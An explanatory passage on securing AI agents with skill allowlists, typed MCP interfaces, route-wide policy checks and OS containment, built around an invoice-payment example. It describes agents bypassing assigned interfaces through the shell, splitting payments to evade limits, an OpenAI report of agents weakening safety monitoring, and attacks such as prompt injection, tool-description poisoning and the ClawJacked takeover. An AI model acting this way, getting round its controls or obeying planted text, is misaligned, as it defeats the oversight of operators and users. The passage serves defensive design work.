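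An agent can use both skills and MCP, though Willison's *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* suggested that skills might matter more. A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, has experimented with servers that supply skills along with their tools. Models often tried the tools without reading the skills, and sometimes failed before they found the instructions. Telling the model to read the skill first helped, but it helped less as the prompt grew.

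Agents don't always use the interface they are given. Before their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs and left other ways to reach GitHub available. Agents used the MCP tools exclusively in only six runs, and in another six they did all the work through the shell. Telling agents to use the assigned interface made little difference. Removing the login details that the shell needed to reach GitHub worked better.

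## What a dedicated interface can enforce, and the risks it adds

Suppose that a user asks an agent to give Dana, a contractor, read access to a code repository named `invoice-tools`. The company's policy lets agents grant read access to that repository and nothing more. The agent could use a dialog, a command or an API call. (The command and the call here are invented, but real ones look much the same.)

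| Route | What the agent sends | What the policy check has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog | A click on the "Add" button | Which repository the window belongs to, which person and role the form shows, and whether any of this has changed since the screenshot |
| Command | `repo-admin grant invoice-tools dana` | How the program will interpret the text, and which role it grants if the command names none |
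| API call | `grant_access` with the inputs `invoice-tools`, `dana` and `read` | Whether the policy permits these three values |

All three routes make the same change to the same list of access rights. The click contains no names. The command includes two of the three facts but leaves the role to the program's default, which might be write access. The API call includes all three, so a one-line rule can check it.

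But the rule protects the repository only if it covers every route. If the company checks API calls but not the command, an agent denied write access through the API can run the command instead. A capable agent may do this just to finish its task, even without an attacker.

### The premises of the argument

The security argument for dedicated interfaces depends on four assumptions: a fixed rule can determine from an operation's inputs whether to allow it, the interface offers only the operations a task needs, the rule is enforced outside the model, and the agent has no other way to reach the same resource. A weakness in any of the first three lets some harmful calls through. If the fourth is false, the agent can bypass the interface entirely.

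### Judging an operation by its inputs

A repository name and a role are easy to check because each comes from a short list, but many other inputs are less constrained. For example, `file_invoice` defines a strict pattern for its `month` field but accepts any text in its `file` field. If the server doesn't check which file that text refers to, a call could reach a file outside the Downloads folder, even though the operation looks narrow.

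*My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for this flaw in MCP servers. It infers which files each tool should be able to reach, runs the server, and checks whether the response contains the contents of a test file outside that boundary. The server can fix the flaw by finding the file's real location before opening it and refusing anything outside the permitted folder.

Rules also work less well on combinations of permitted operations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents a scanner that finds flaws that appear only when an agent chains several tools, and confirms them by reproducing them in a sandbox. The scanner covers only chains within a single server, although servers can share data with each other through files, web requests, prompts or credentials. An agent connected to both a document server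 and an email server would therefore need some other protection.

### Rules that depend on the user's purpose

Because the same operation can be safe for one request and harmful for another, Gong and colleagues designed CSAgent, an access-control system whose policies depend on the function the agent wants to run, the user's intent and the current context. For deleting a file, the conditions might be:

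| User's intent | Conditions for deletion |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Remove duplicates or outdated versions | The file is a verified duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

CSAgent runs a function only when every condition for that function under the given intent is true. Harmless functions, such as reading the time, need no conditions. The most dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always need the user's confirmation.

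A language model drafts the policies before anyone uses the agent, so developers can review and correct them. Drafting them in advance also keeps them the same for every user. When Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, the versions scored only about 0.76 for similarity, where 1 means identical. While the agent runs, a model picks the user's intent from a fixed list, and ordinary software checks the conditions.

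CSAgent can also protect agents that use screens or commands, but policies are much easier to write for typed operations because an API's documentation usually explains what each function does. To find out what each button in a graphical program does, CSAgent has to analyze the source code, which many companies don't publish.

CSAgent reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 47.18% to 1.97% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call APIs. The rate was 4.82% with a comparison system that wrote its policies while the agent was running. CSAgent failed to block 0.11% of harmful actions in tests with shell commands and 1.21% in tests with phone screens. These tests were more artificial because the researchers paired users' requests with mismatched actions instead of attacking a working agent.

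Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks overall, based on the geometric mean of the three failure rates. The very low rate for shell commands pulls that mean down. With an ordinary average, the share of attacks blocked is 98.9%, which is still high. The first set of policies was incomplete. After one round of corrections, CSAgent blocked every attack in the shell and phone tests, but that result doesn't show how the corrected policies would handle new attacks.

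The protection also stopped agents from finishing some legitimate work. In the AgentDojo attacks, agents completed 35.5% of their users' tasks with CSAgent and 53.8% without it. CSAgent often blocked actions that depended on email or web pages, and the test ended a task at the first refusal. In practice, the user could approve the blocked action, but would see more approval prompts. CSAgent added 6.83% to the running time on average, but 48% on AgentDojo.

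CSAgent assumes that the operating system and the applications are trustworthy. It can restrain a model that an attacker has misled, but it cannot detect an MCP server that accepts a permitted call and secretly does something else.

### Offering only what the task needs

Leaving an operation out is the surest way to prevent it, but developers have good reason to include more, since agents fail when an operation they need is missing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server exposed more than 90 tools, including high-risk ones. The setup that Alier Forment and colleagues tested had 44. An agent needs one tool to give Dana access, or two if it has to look up her account.

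The set of tools can also grow without anyone's approval. Almost all the products that paper discusses enabled new tools as soon as a server added them. If an update to the GitHub server added a tool for deleting repositories, the agent could use it immediately. The paper recommends an allowlist of approved tools. When a new tool appears, the harness should block it and prompt the user or an administrator to review it.

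Agentic AI Foundation describes a stricter arrangement that GitHub uses for its own agent workflows. The MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and an allowlist at a gateway determines which tools the agent can see. An agent that read a hostile instruction in someone's code could not grant access through this MCP server. It would have to send the request to the separate job, which could apply the rule about `invoice-tools`.

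### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system to explain why checks should run outside the model. In their comparison, the model is a user who might be deceived, and the harness is the kernel, the core program that controls access to the computer's resources. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed requests programs use to ask the kernel to act. Skills correspond to programs, and the prompt corresponds to memory. An operating system is supposed to enforce its rules even if the user is tricked, and a harness should do the same when the model is tricked.

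A narrow interface makes access easier to control because there are fewer paths to check. On many operating systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, so the kernel can check it there. An agent, however, may be able to read the same file with a file tool, several shell commands or a program that came with a skill. A malicious skill might also replace a trusted tool with its own version. Pirch and colleagues recommend that harnesses fix the list of tools so that skills cannot alter it, check every input, and provide narrow operations for writing files, using the network and handling passwords.

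In a test of 16 attacks on four agents, an attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries. OpenClaw was vulnerable to all 16, NemoClaw to 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot to seven each. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the relevant features, which is some evidence for keeping interfaces small. All four agents let one user obtain another user's data and sent messages to people they should not have contacted. The results show which barriers were missing or incomplete, but not how often such attacks happen.

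Li, Huang and colleagues compared agents with operating systems in more detail, using 116 operating-system mechanisms from textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent in agents, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. For example, an operating system keeps each program's memory separate, whereas an agent usually puts the results of all its tools into one prompt.

Using a second model to approve actions doesn't fully solve this, because persuasive text can change a model's decision but not the result of a rule that compares a role with the word `read`. Li, Huang and colleagues found that one such monitoring model received text that the agent controlled, so a compromised agent could try to influence its decisions.

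### Enforcing a skill's permissions

Pirch and colleagues suggest that skills should declare the permissions they need, as phone apps do, and that the harness should enforce them at every tool call. A weather skill could then look up a forecast but not read email. IronClaw already has a simple version of this, with four permissions for tools that run in its sandbox.

Skills are harder to restrict than apps because a skill's instructions are text that the model reads. Once they are in the prompt, the harness cannot reliably tell whether a tool call came from the skill, the user's request or a line in an invoice. It could limit the whole session to the skill's permissions, but that would also restrict the user's other requests.

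A better option is to run each skill in a sub-agent with a fresh context and its own short list of tools. The invoice skill would get `file_invoice` and a tool for reading PDFs in the Downloads folder, and the main agent would receive only the results. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions, so the harness would have to remove those the skill doesn't need. It should also restrict what the sub-agent can return, for example to file names and dates, because hostile text from an invoice could otherwise reach the main agent.

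### Covering every route

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that applies one policy to every known way of making a change. For the repository, it would work as follows:

1. Administrators start with the list of access rights and trace back every dialog, command, API call, script and MCP tool that can change it. Every path from one of these to the list must go through a shared checkpoint. Software tests this by removing the checkpoint from a map of the routes. If any route still reaches the list, there is a way around the checkpoint.
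2. Software for each route translates the agent's action into a common description of its effect. The description has ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient. The software fills in any defaults, so the policy can see whether a command that names no role would grant read or write access.
3. If the policy allows the effect, the agent receives a ticket for that route only. An agent that gets a ticket for the dialog and tries to use it with the command loses the ticket and has to apply again, because the two routes may have different defaults.
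4. Just before the change, the system translates the action again and checks that the repository, the permission and the record of earlier actions still match the ticket. Each ticket works once. The system reports success only if it gets a valid receipt, and if the receipt is missing, it reports the outcome as unknown, so that the agent doesn't assume failure and repeat the action.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software, for a total of 3,464 runs. Of these, 960 ended in the change, 2,312 in a refusal, and 192 in the change after the agent obtained a new ticket. All of them matched the expected result. The researchers also worked out how weaker protections would have handled the same scenarios:

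| Protection | Scenarios handled correctly, of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A check on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy for all interfaces, without the ticket and commit checks | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The first result is worse than it looks, because 480 of those 576 scenarios were permitted actions that would have succeeded without any check. The check on the graphical interface stopped 96 of the 1,156 scenarios that should have been refused, or about 8%. The shared policy missed 292 scenarios. The agent switched routes after approval in 96 of them, and something changed between approval and action in another 96. In the other 100, the agent read protected data through one interface and tried to send it out through another.

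The percentages depend on the mix of scenarios, which Zhu and Wang chose. They tested the design with synthetic data in a simulated environment and have not released the software. The results show that the design does what its rules require, but not how well it would work in a real company.

The guarantee covers only the routes that administrators list. If they forget to list an old script that writes directly to the access rights, an agent can still use that script. The protocol also doesn't interpret free-form shell commands. Zhu and Wang recommend that shells and scripts offer only constrained, typed operations or stay outside the protected system.

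A company may be able to satisfy the fourth premise more simply by controlling credentials. If only the server behind `grant_access` has a login that can change access rights, any shell command the agent writes to change them will fail. This works for remote services but is harder for local files, which any program running under the user's account can usually open.

### Misleading tool descriptions

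A dedicated interface also gives the model new text to read. In tool poisoning, a server's author hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (2025) notes that these instructions, unlike an injection in a tool's output, influence the model before any tool has run. The two attacks need separate tests, because the success rate of injections written for tool outputs fell sharply when the paper's researchers moved them into descriptions.

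*MCPXKIT* (2025) measured success rates above 70% for attacks using two kinds of misleading tool description. One kind changed how the agent used a different, harmless tool, and the other claimed that its own tool was the best choice. The researchers ran each attack only ten times, and the rate may now be much lower because models have become more resistant to injection since 2025.

A harness can store a hash of each tool's definition when the user approves the tool, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, recommends this because the protocol has no built-in way to confirm that a tool is the same as when the user approved it. The hash covers only the text of the definition, so the owner of a remote server can still change what the tool does without changing its definition.

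The Model Context Protocol specification treats labels such as "read-only" as hints, which the harness should not trust by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Only 325 of the 1,856 tools examined in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used these labels, and only 7% of descriptions contained any security information.

That paper proposes adding security guidance to the descriptions, which could help an honest model avoid a dangerous input. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) instead keeps policy out of the descriptions on its hardened test servers, which enforce limits through allowlists and checks on sensitive inputs. This is safer because a model can ignore or misread a description, but the server checks every call. It also makes poisoning easier to spot, since a reviewer can reject any description that contains instructions for the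 model.

### What MCP authorization covers

An honest server can also be tricked into misusing its authority, as happened with the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. For example, the server behind `grant_access` might hold a login for every repository in the company. If it doesn't check who is calling, anyone who can call it gains the same power.

The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 deals with part of this problem through stronger authorization, which Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists among the main changes. The rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) use OAuth, a common standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The server tells the agent's software which permissions, called scopes, a request needs. The user approves them, usually in a browser, and the software receives an access token to send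 with each request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it to pass a user's token on to another service. A server that acts as a go-between under a single fixed identity must also get the user's consent for each newly registered program. Without these rules, a program could use permission that the user gave for a different purpose. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the relationships between these programs and servers may extend across several organizations, which makes such mistakes easier.

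If a later request needs more access, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes. The agent's software then requests those scopes together with all the ones it requested before. This saves the user from approving the same scopes twice, but the agent's access tends to grow over a long task. Anyone who wants to limit that access has to remove old permissions separately.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that exchanges text directly with the harness gets its credentials from its environment instead, so it may run with the user's full ambient authority even if it offers only `file_invoice`.

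The rules also don't determine whether an agent should use a particular server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), from two months before the July release, notes that a malicious site can have a valid web certificate. It proposes a separate check before the harness accepts a server, a limit on how sensitive the data sent to that server may be, and a record of each decision.

Authorization has to apply to individual records as well as to whole servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that MCP no longer keeps sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls therefore issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary input. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a shopping cart number. An agent that knows the number may not be allowed to use that cart, so the server must check who owns the cart on every call.

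### Hidden tools that still work

A harness can leave `grant_access` off the list of tools it shows the model. This saves space in the prompt and makes an accidental call less likely. But the model could still learn the tool's name from a skill or a manual and write a script that calls the server directly, and hiding the tool does not make the server reject that call.

Zhu and Wang cite research by Li, Wang and Manoharan showing that scripts can bypass controls that only filter the list of tools. The server, or a gateway that every call must pass through, therefore has to refuse forbidden calls. An administrator can test this by calling a hidden tool with the agent's credentials. The list may still help guide the model, but it should match what the server allows.

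### Local services that a web page can reach

Some local interfaces accept network connections from other programs on the same computer. Developers often trust these connections more than outside ones, but a web browser on that computer runs code from the websites its user visits.

The ClawJacked flaw arose because OpenClaw trusted connections from the user's own computer. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a malicious website could connect to OpenClaw's local control service through the visitor's browser. The service had a password, but it did not limit wrong guesses from local connections, and it approved new devices from the same computer without asking the user. An attacker who guessed the password could control the agent, read its logs and run commands on connected devices.

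Oasis Security demonstrated a complete takeover and reported it to OpenClaw's developers, who rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* reports that the fix tightened the rules for these connections and reduced trust in local ones. Oasis Security gives the first safe version as 2026.2.25 and Techzine as 2026.2.26, so users should have 2026.2.26 or later.

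Neither account counts the real victims. Holzbauer and colleagues cite a search that found 55,561 OpenClaw installations visible on the internet. That figure indicates how many people exposed the agent to outsiders, but not how many were vulnerable to ClawJacked, which could also affect installations that were not visible.

Other local services need the same protections: they must check which website or program is connecting, require a long random key instead of a human-chosen password, limit failed attempts, and ask the user to approve each new device. A local MCP server can avoid the problem by exchanging text directly with the harness, without opening a network connection.

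### New code to maintain

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points out that every integration adds code and permissions that the user has to trust. Each one also needs updates when the application behind it changes. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities in its first months, including five of critical severity and 41 of high severity. OpenClaw is much larger than a typical interface, so a server with one operation should have far fewer, but a company might run dozens of servers.

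A simple server can limit this risk by running under its own account. The server behind `file_invoice` needs access to only two folders, so a mistake in its code should not expose the user's email. Pirch and colleagues similarly argue that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if the separate parts have less power than the core did. A server that runs with all the user's permissions alongside an unrestricted shell makes the agent less secure, because it adds new flaws and leaves the existing routes of attack open.

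## A deployment that uses both controls

Most products don't connect the review of skills with the limits on what an agent can do. For example, once a reviewer approves an invoice skill, it can use any tool the session offers. The two controls work better together if the approval also lists the operations the skill may call and something outside the model enforces that list.

### An approval that names operations

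Suppose that a company approves a skill called `payment-drafting`. The approval record could be as simple as this (the format is invented):

```
skill:       payment-drafting, version 1.2
files:       SHA-256 hash of the approved folder
operations:  find_supplier, draft_payment, flag_invoice
scripts:     none
```

The skill's author may propose the list of operations, but the company's reviewer decides it. This is the main difference from the `allowed-tools` field in a skill's header, which the author controls. The company's software then applies the record:

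1. When the agent loads the skill, the harness calculates the hash of the folder and refuses the skill if the hash doesn't match.
2. The harness starts a sub-agent that has only the three listed operations.
3. The sub-agent's connection to the payment server uses a short-lived credential that is valid only for those operations.
4. The server checks the credential on every call and refuses any other operation.
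5. A new version of the skill needs a new approval record, even if it calls the same operations.

The sub-agent can perform an operation only if it is approved for the skill, the user is allowed to perform it, and the company allows this agent to perform it. Approving a skill therefore never lets a junior clerk's agent do something the clerk isn't allowed to do.

Each skill needs its own sub-agent. If two skills share a session and the harness allows every operation on either skill's list, each skill can use the other's operations. If the harness allows only the operations on both lists, both skills may lack operations they need.

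This kind of approval also makes the reviewer's work easier. It is hard to tell whether 300 lines of instructions could ever cause harm, but fairly easy to tell whether a skill for drafting payments needs to send email. The reviewer still has to read the instructions, because a skill can misuse its approved operations.

### Windows' agent registry and workspace

Microsoft is building a similar arrangement into Windows for MCP servers, which it calls agent connectors. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a planned registry that would list only servers with signed code, an identity that Windows could verify, a list of the privileges they required, tool definitions that could not change while the server ran, and security testing of the operations they offered.

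The registry reached public preview that November. On each computer, it lists the connectors that agents there can find and use. The criteria in Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) are trusted signing, a declaration of the minimum capabilities the connector needs, and containment. They do not mention the security testing in the earlier plan. A signature makes it possible to block a bad connector later, but it doesn't mean that anyone has read the code. A company that wants a reviewed catalog still has to review the connectors itself.

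Calls between agents and the listed connectors go through a Windows proxy, which verifies the caller, applies permissions and logs the call. Origin reverse-engineered the registry's software and found a database that stores users' consent decisions and a record of every interaction. It also noted that Microsoft had published little about how the system enforces access control, which makes it harder for outsiders to look for ways around the proxy.

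A contained connector runs in a separate Windows session under its own agent account. According to Microsoft, it cannot directly reach the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows. It must also list its tools in a manifest file in its package, so a reviewer can see the whole interface in advance. It can still access the internet and run programs within its own session.

The file permissions are less precise than Microsoft's original plan, in which users would approve each pairing of a client and a tool. In the preview, a user who lets one connector read their files also lets every other connector in the same host application read them. Since connectors can reach the internet, a weather connector in the same application could send the invoices to a stranger. A company can avoid this by giving its accounts agent a separate host application with no unrelated connectors.

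Windows gives agents that click and type a separate desktop, called the agent workspace, where each agent works under its own account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that agents can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. The user can always allow access, decide each time or never allow it, but the choice covers all six folders together. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which does so for everyone who uses the computer. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes the workspace as built on security boundaries that the company will defend, so Microsoft should treat a way through them as a flaw to fix.

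Users can weaken the registry's protection by turning on a built-in setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". According to Microsoft, this lets the registry include connectors installed directly as MCP bundles without a package identity, which cannot run contained. Developers need the setting for testing. Administrators can set a minimum security level for connectors on company computers, and an accounts department has no reason to go below the standard level.

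Much of this was unfinished in late 2026. Microsoft announced the workspace as a private preview, and still warns in the registry's documentation that the product may change substantially before release. The most mature part is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available in October 2026. It lets developers specify the files and network destinations that an agent, or code written by an agent, may use. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the agents that support MXC, with Claude Code to follow.

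Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of isolation that MXC offers. Process isolation runs quickly inside the user's own session and suits coding agents. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and keeps it away from the user's clipboard and screen, which is a better fit for an accounts agent that runs for hours. Stronger isolation in very small virtual machines was still on Microsoft's roadmap in June.

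### Organization-wide allowlists

Coding-agent vendors give administrators settings that employees cannot override. In Claude Code, an administrator can list the marketplaces employees may install plugins from, and an empty list blocks all marketplaces. A separate allowlist covers MCP servers, which the administrator can identify by name, by web address or by the command that starts them. Identifying a server by name alone is weak protection, because users choose the names of the servers they add. Administrators can also block every hook except those the company supplies.

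Codex has a similar requirements file, in which an administrator can limit sandbox settings and name the approved MCP servers. GitHub lets companies restrict Copilot to the servers in a registry they choose. In late 2025, GitHub warned in its documentation that this check compared only names and that a user could get around it by editing a configuration file. An administrator should therefore test an allowlist by trying to install something that isn't on it.

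Microsoft is extending this approach from plugins to whole agents. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature of Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company computers, that finds the agents on each device. If one is unapproved, Intune marks the device as noncompliant, and the device loses access to company data. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes another Intune feature that sets a particular agent's access to each folder as deny, read-only or read-write. That feature was in private preview on 20 November 2026, so most companies could not yet use it.

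### An accounts agent

Suppose that a wholesaler receives 400 invoices a month and wants an agent to prepare the payments but not send them. The company's catalog contains two skills for this agent. `invoice-reading` extracts the details from each PDF, and `payment-drafting` turns those details into draft payments. Between them, the skills can call five operations:

| Operation | Skill that may call it | Limit that the server enforces |
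|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | `invoice-reading` | One shared folder, read-only |
| `read_invoice` | `invoice-reading` | Only PDFs in that folder |
| `find_supplier` | `payment-drafting` | Existing suppliers only, with no changes to their records |
| `draft_payment` | `payment-drafting` | At most $5,000 in total per invoice; bank details come from the supplier's record |
| `flag_invoice` | Both | A reason from a fixed list |

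The agent has no operation for sending payments, changing a supplier's bank details, sending email, opening web pages or running commands. Its login to the accounting system can create draft payments but cannot release them. An employee releases each payment with a different login, after comparing the draft with the original PDF invoice. The screen the employee uses does not show the agent's summary of the invoice, because if the agent had been misled, its summary would be misleading too.

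The sub-agent that reads invoices passes on only four values: the supplier's tax number, the invoice number, the date and the amount. Each has a strict format. The sub-agent that drafts payments therefore never reads the text of an invoice.

On Windows, the company could package the server behind these operations as a signed connector. The agent session allows internet access by default, so the company would also have to block the connector's access to everything online except the accounting system.

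### Five ways it could go wrong

An employee finds a skill online that is advertised as a faster way to match invoices but secretly searches for saved passwords. The allowlist stops the employee from installing it. If the skill's author submits it to the company's catalog instead, reviewers may catch it, although scanners miss some attacks. If they approve the skill, it runs without a command line, a browser or any access to passwords, so it can't steal them. It could still produce bad drafts or leave invoices unpaid. This protection fails if the harness runs commands embedded in a skill's text before the model reads that text, so the company has to turn that feature off.

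An attacker might instead take over the account of the honest developer who wrote `invoice-reading` and publish a harmful version 1.3. The company's computers keep running version 1.2 because the approval is pinned to that version's hash. If reviewers later approve version 1.3 by mistake, the interface still limits what it can do, as it would for any malicious skill.

It would be much worse if an attacker compromised the connector's publisher, because the connector's code enforces the limits in the table. If reviewers missed the change, an altered connector could ignore the $5,000 limit or enter a stranger's bank account in a draft. The accounting system would still block the agent's login from releasing the payment, so the employee would have a chance to notice the wrong account.

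The catalog doesn't protect against hidden instructions in an invoice, since both skills are honest. Suppose the hidden text tells the agent to pay a new bank account and email the supplier list to an outside address. The agent can do neither, because the bank details come from the supplier's record and it has no operation for sending email. The text could still make the agent report $4,900 instead of $490, which would benefit a dishonest supplier. The employee should see the difference in the PDF. If the visible invoice also asks for $4,900, the supplier is committing ordinary invoice fraud, and the company needs to compare invoices with its purchase orders.

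An agent can also make a mistake, such as reading the European-style amount "1.250" (1,250) as 1.25. In their paper on OpenClaw, Li and colleagues list "harmful misoperation" as one of four classes of agent risk. They use the term for cases where an agent turns an unclear or partly observed goal into an irreversible action that the user did not intend. Security reviewers probably won't catch the mistake unless they also test the skill on sample invoices. The server can refuse duplicates and amounts over the limit, but $1.25 is under the limit. Because the agent only makes drafts, the employee can correct the amount before any money moves.

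The last case is an agent that pursues its task by means nobody approved. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Microsoft's announcement of the general release of MXC, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives a simpler example, in which a coding agent must update a website and decides that the fastest way is to change the live server's configuration. Microsoft addresses this by keeping the policy outside the agent's control, so the agent cannot grant itself more access.

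Limiting the agent's operations works when the agent needs one it doesn't have. For example, an accounts agent told to clear the backlog by Friday cannot release payments itself. But it could still use permitted operations in a way nobody intended. If the server refuses a draft for an $8,000 invoice because it exceeds a limit, the agent might make two drafts of $4,000. The server must therefore apply the limit to the total for each invoice. The agent could still split the drafts between two invented invoice numbers, so the server should also check that each number matches a PDF it has received. The logs should be stored where the agent's account cannot change them.

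| Threat | Reviewed catalog and allowlist | Restricted interface | Harm that could still reach the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | Stops it if it comes from outside the catalog; may miss it in review | Limits it | False or missing drafts |
| Compromised publisher | Stops the update until someone reviews it | Limits a bad skill, but not a bad connector | False drafts, or a stranger's bank account if the connector is bad |
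| Instructions in an invoice | Misses them | Limits them | A false amount |
| Honest mistake | Usually misses it | Limits it | A wrong amount below $5,000 |
| Unapproved means | Misses them | Stops those that need a missing operation; may miss misuse of a permitted one | Drafts that evade a rule |

### What official guidance recommends

Much of the relevant official guidance is older than today's agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's Essential Eight, a list of basic defenses for office networks, includes application control, which lets only approved programs and scripts run. Application control can block a script in an unapproved skill, but not the instructions in SKILL.md, because they are ordinary text. A company therefore also needs an allowlist inside the harness.

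The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists similar controls in SP 800-53, its general catalog of security controls. They include allowing only listed software, least privilege, and dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action. A company that requires two people to approve large payments should not count the agent's draft as one of the approvals.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, gives the example closest to the accounts example. Under "Excessive Agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, it describes an assistant that only needs to read email but has a plugin that can also send it. OWASP recommends using a plugin that can only read, giving it a login with read-only permission, and having a person send each message the assistant drafts. Its later list for agents also includes compromised components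 and rogue agents.

Newer government guidance deals with agents directly. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns of agents that call new tools while running or accept each other's output without checking it, and of information leaking between tasks. For agents in general, it refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the April 2026 guide from the Australian centre and its partners. In the accounts agent, the fixed list of operations addresses the warning about new tools, and the four strictly formatted values reduce the danger of one agent trusting another.

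The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley has published a profile that extends NIST's AI risk management framework to agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the profile the most comprehensive framework publicly available but argues that its controls are too weak. The profile recommends human checkpoints triggered by, for example, a certain number of calls, but the agent may already have made the important decisions by then. An agent may also work around a shutdown mechanism, and stopping one agent does not stop others to which it has delegated work. The paper also criticizes the profile for relying on fixed permissions when an agent's activities can expand as it works.

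The criticism is part of a case for a rival set of 48 controls, so it is not neutral, but its point about timing is right. The accounts agent addresses this by requiring approval before money moves. To shut the agent down, the company should revoke its credentials at the accounting system, which stops every sub-agent at once. The objection to fixed permissions matters less here, because drafting payments takes the same few operations every month. It is more serious for a general assistant whose user may ask for anything.

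### Adoption and cost

Many products have parts of this design. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders and 14 let them write policies. The second figure overstates the protection, because products usually accept policies in plain language and rely on the model to follow them, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave. The survey counted available features and did not measure how many companies turn them on.

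Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management service, since May 2026. This shows that companies want to keep track of their agents. Registering an agent makes it visible to administrators but does not by itself restrict it, and the total doesn't show how many run in a container or with an approved list of tools.

Keeping the deployment running mainly takes people's time. Jaloza (2026) writes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review makes an agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials keep it autonomous but add risk. Microsoft addressed this in its Azure SRE Agent by moving control from the model to the software around it. The wholesaler can also enforce most rules, such as the payment limit, in software and keep human approval for releasing money.

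The design can still save time. In an invented but plausible example, a clerk needs six minutes to enter an invoice by hand and two minutes to check the agent's draft, so 400 invoices a month take 40 hours without the agent and about 13 with it. Reviewing skill updates and maintaining the connector takes ten hours a month, so the company saves about 17 hours. It could save another 13 by letting the agent release payments itself, but then nobody would check the amounts before the money was sent.
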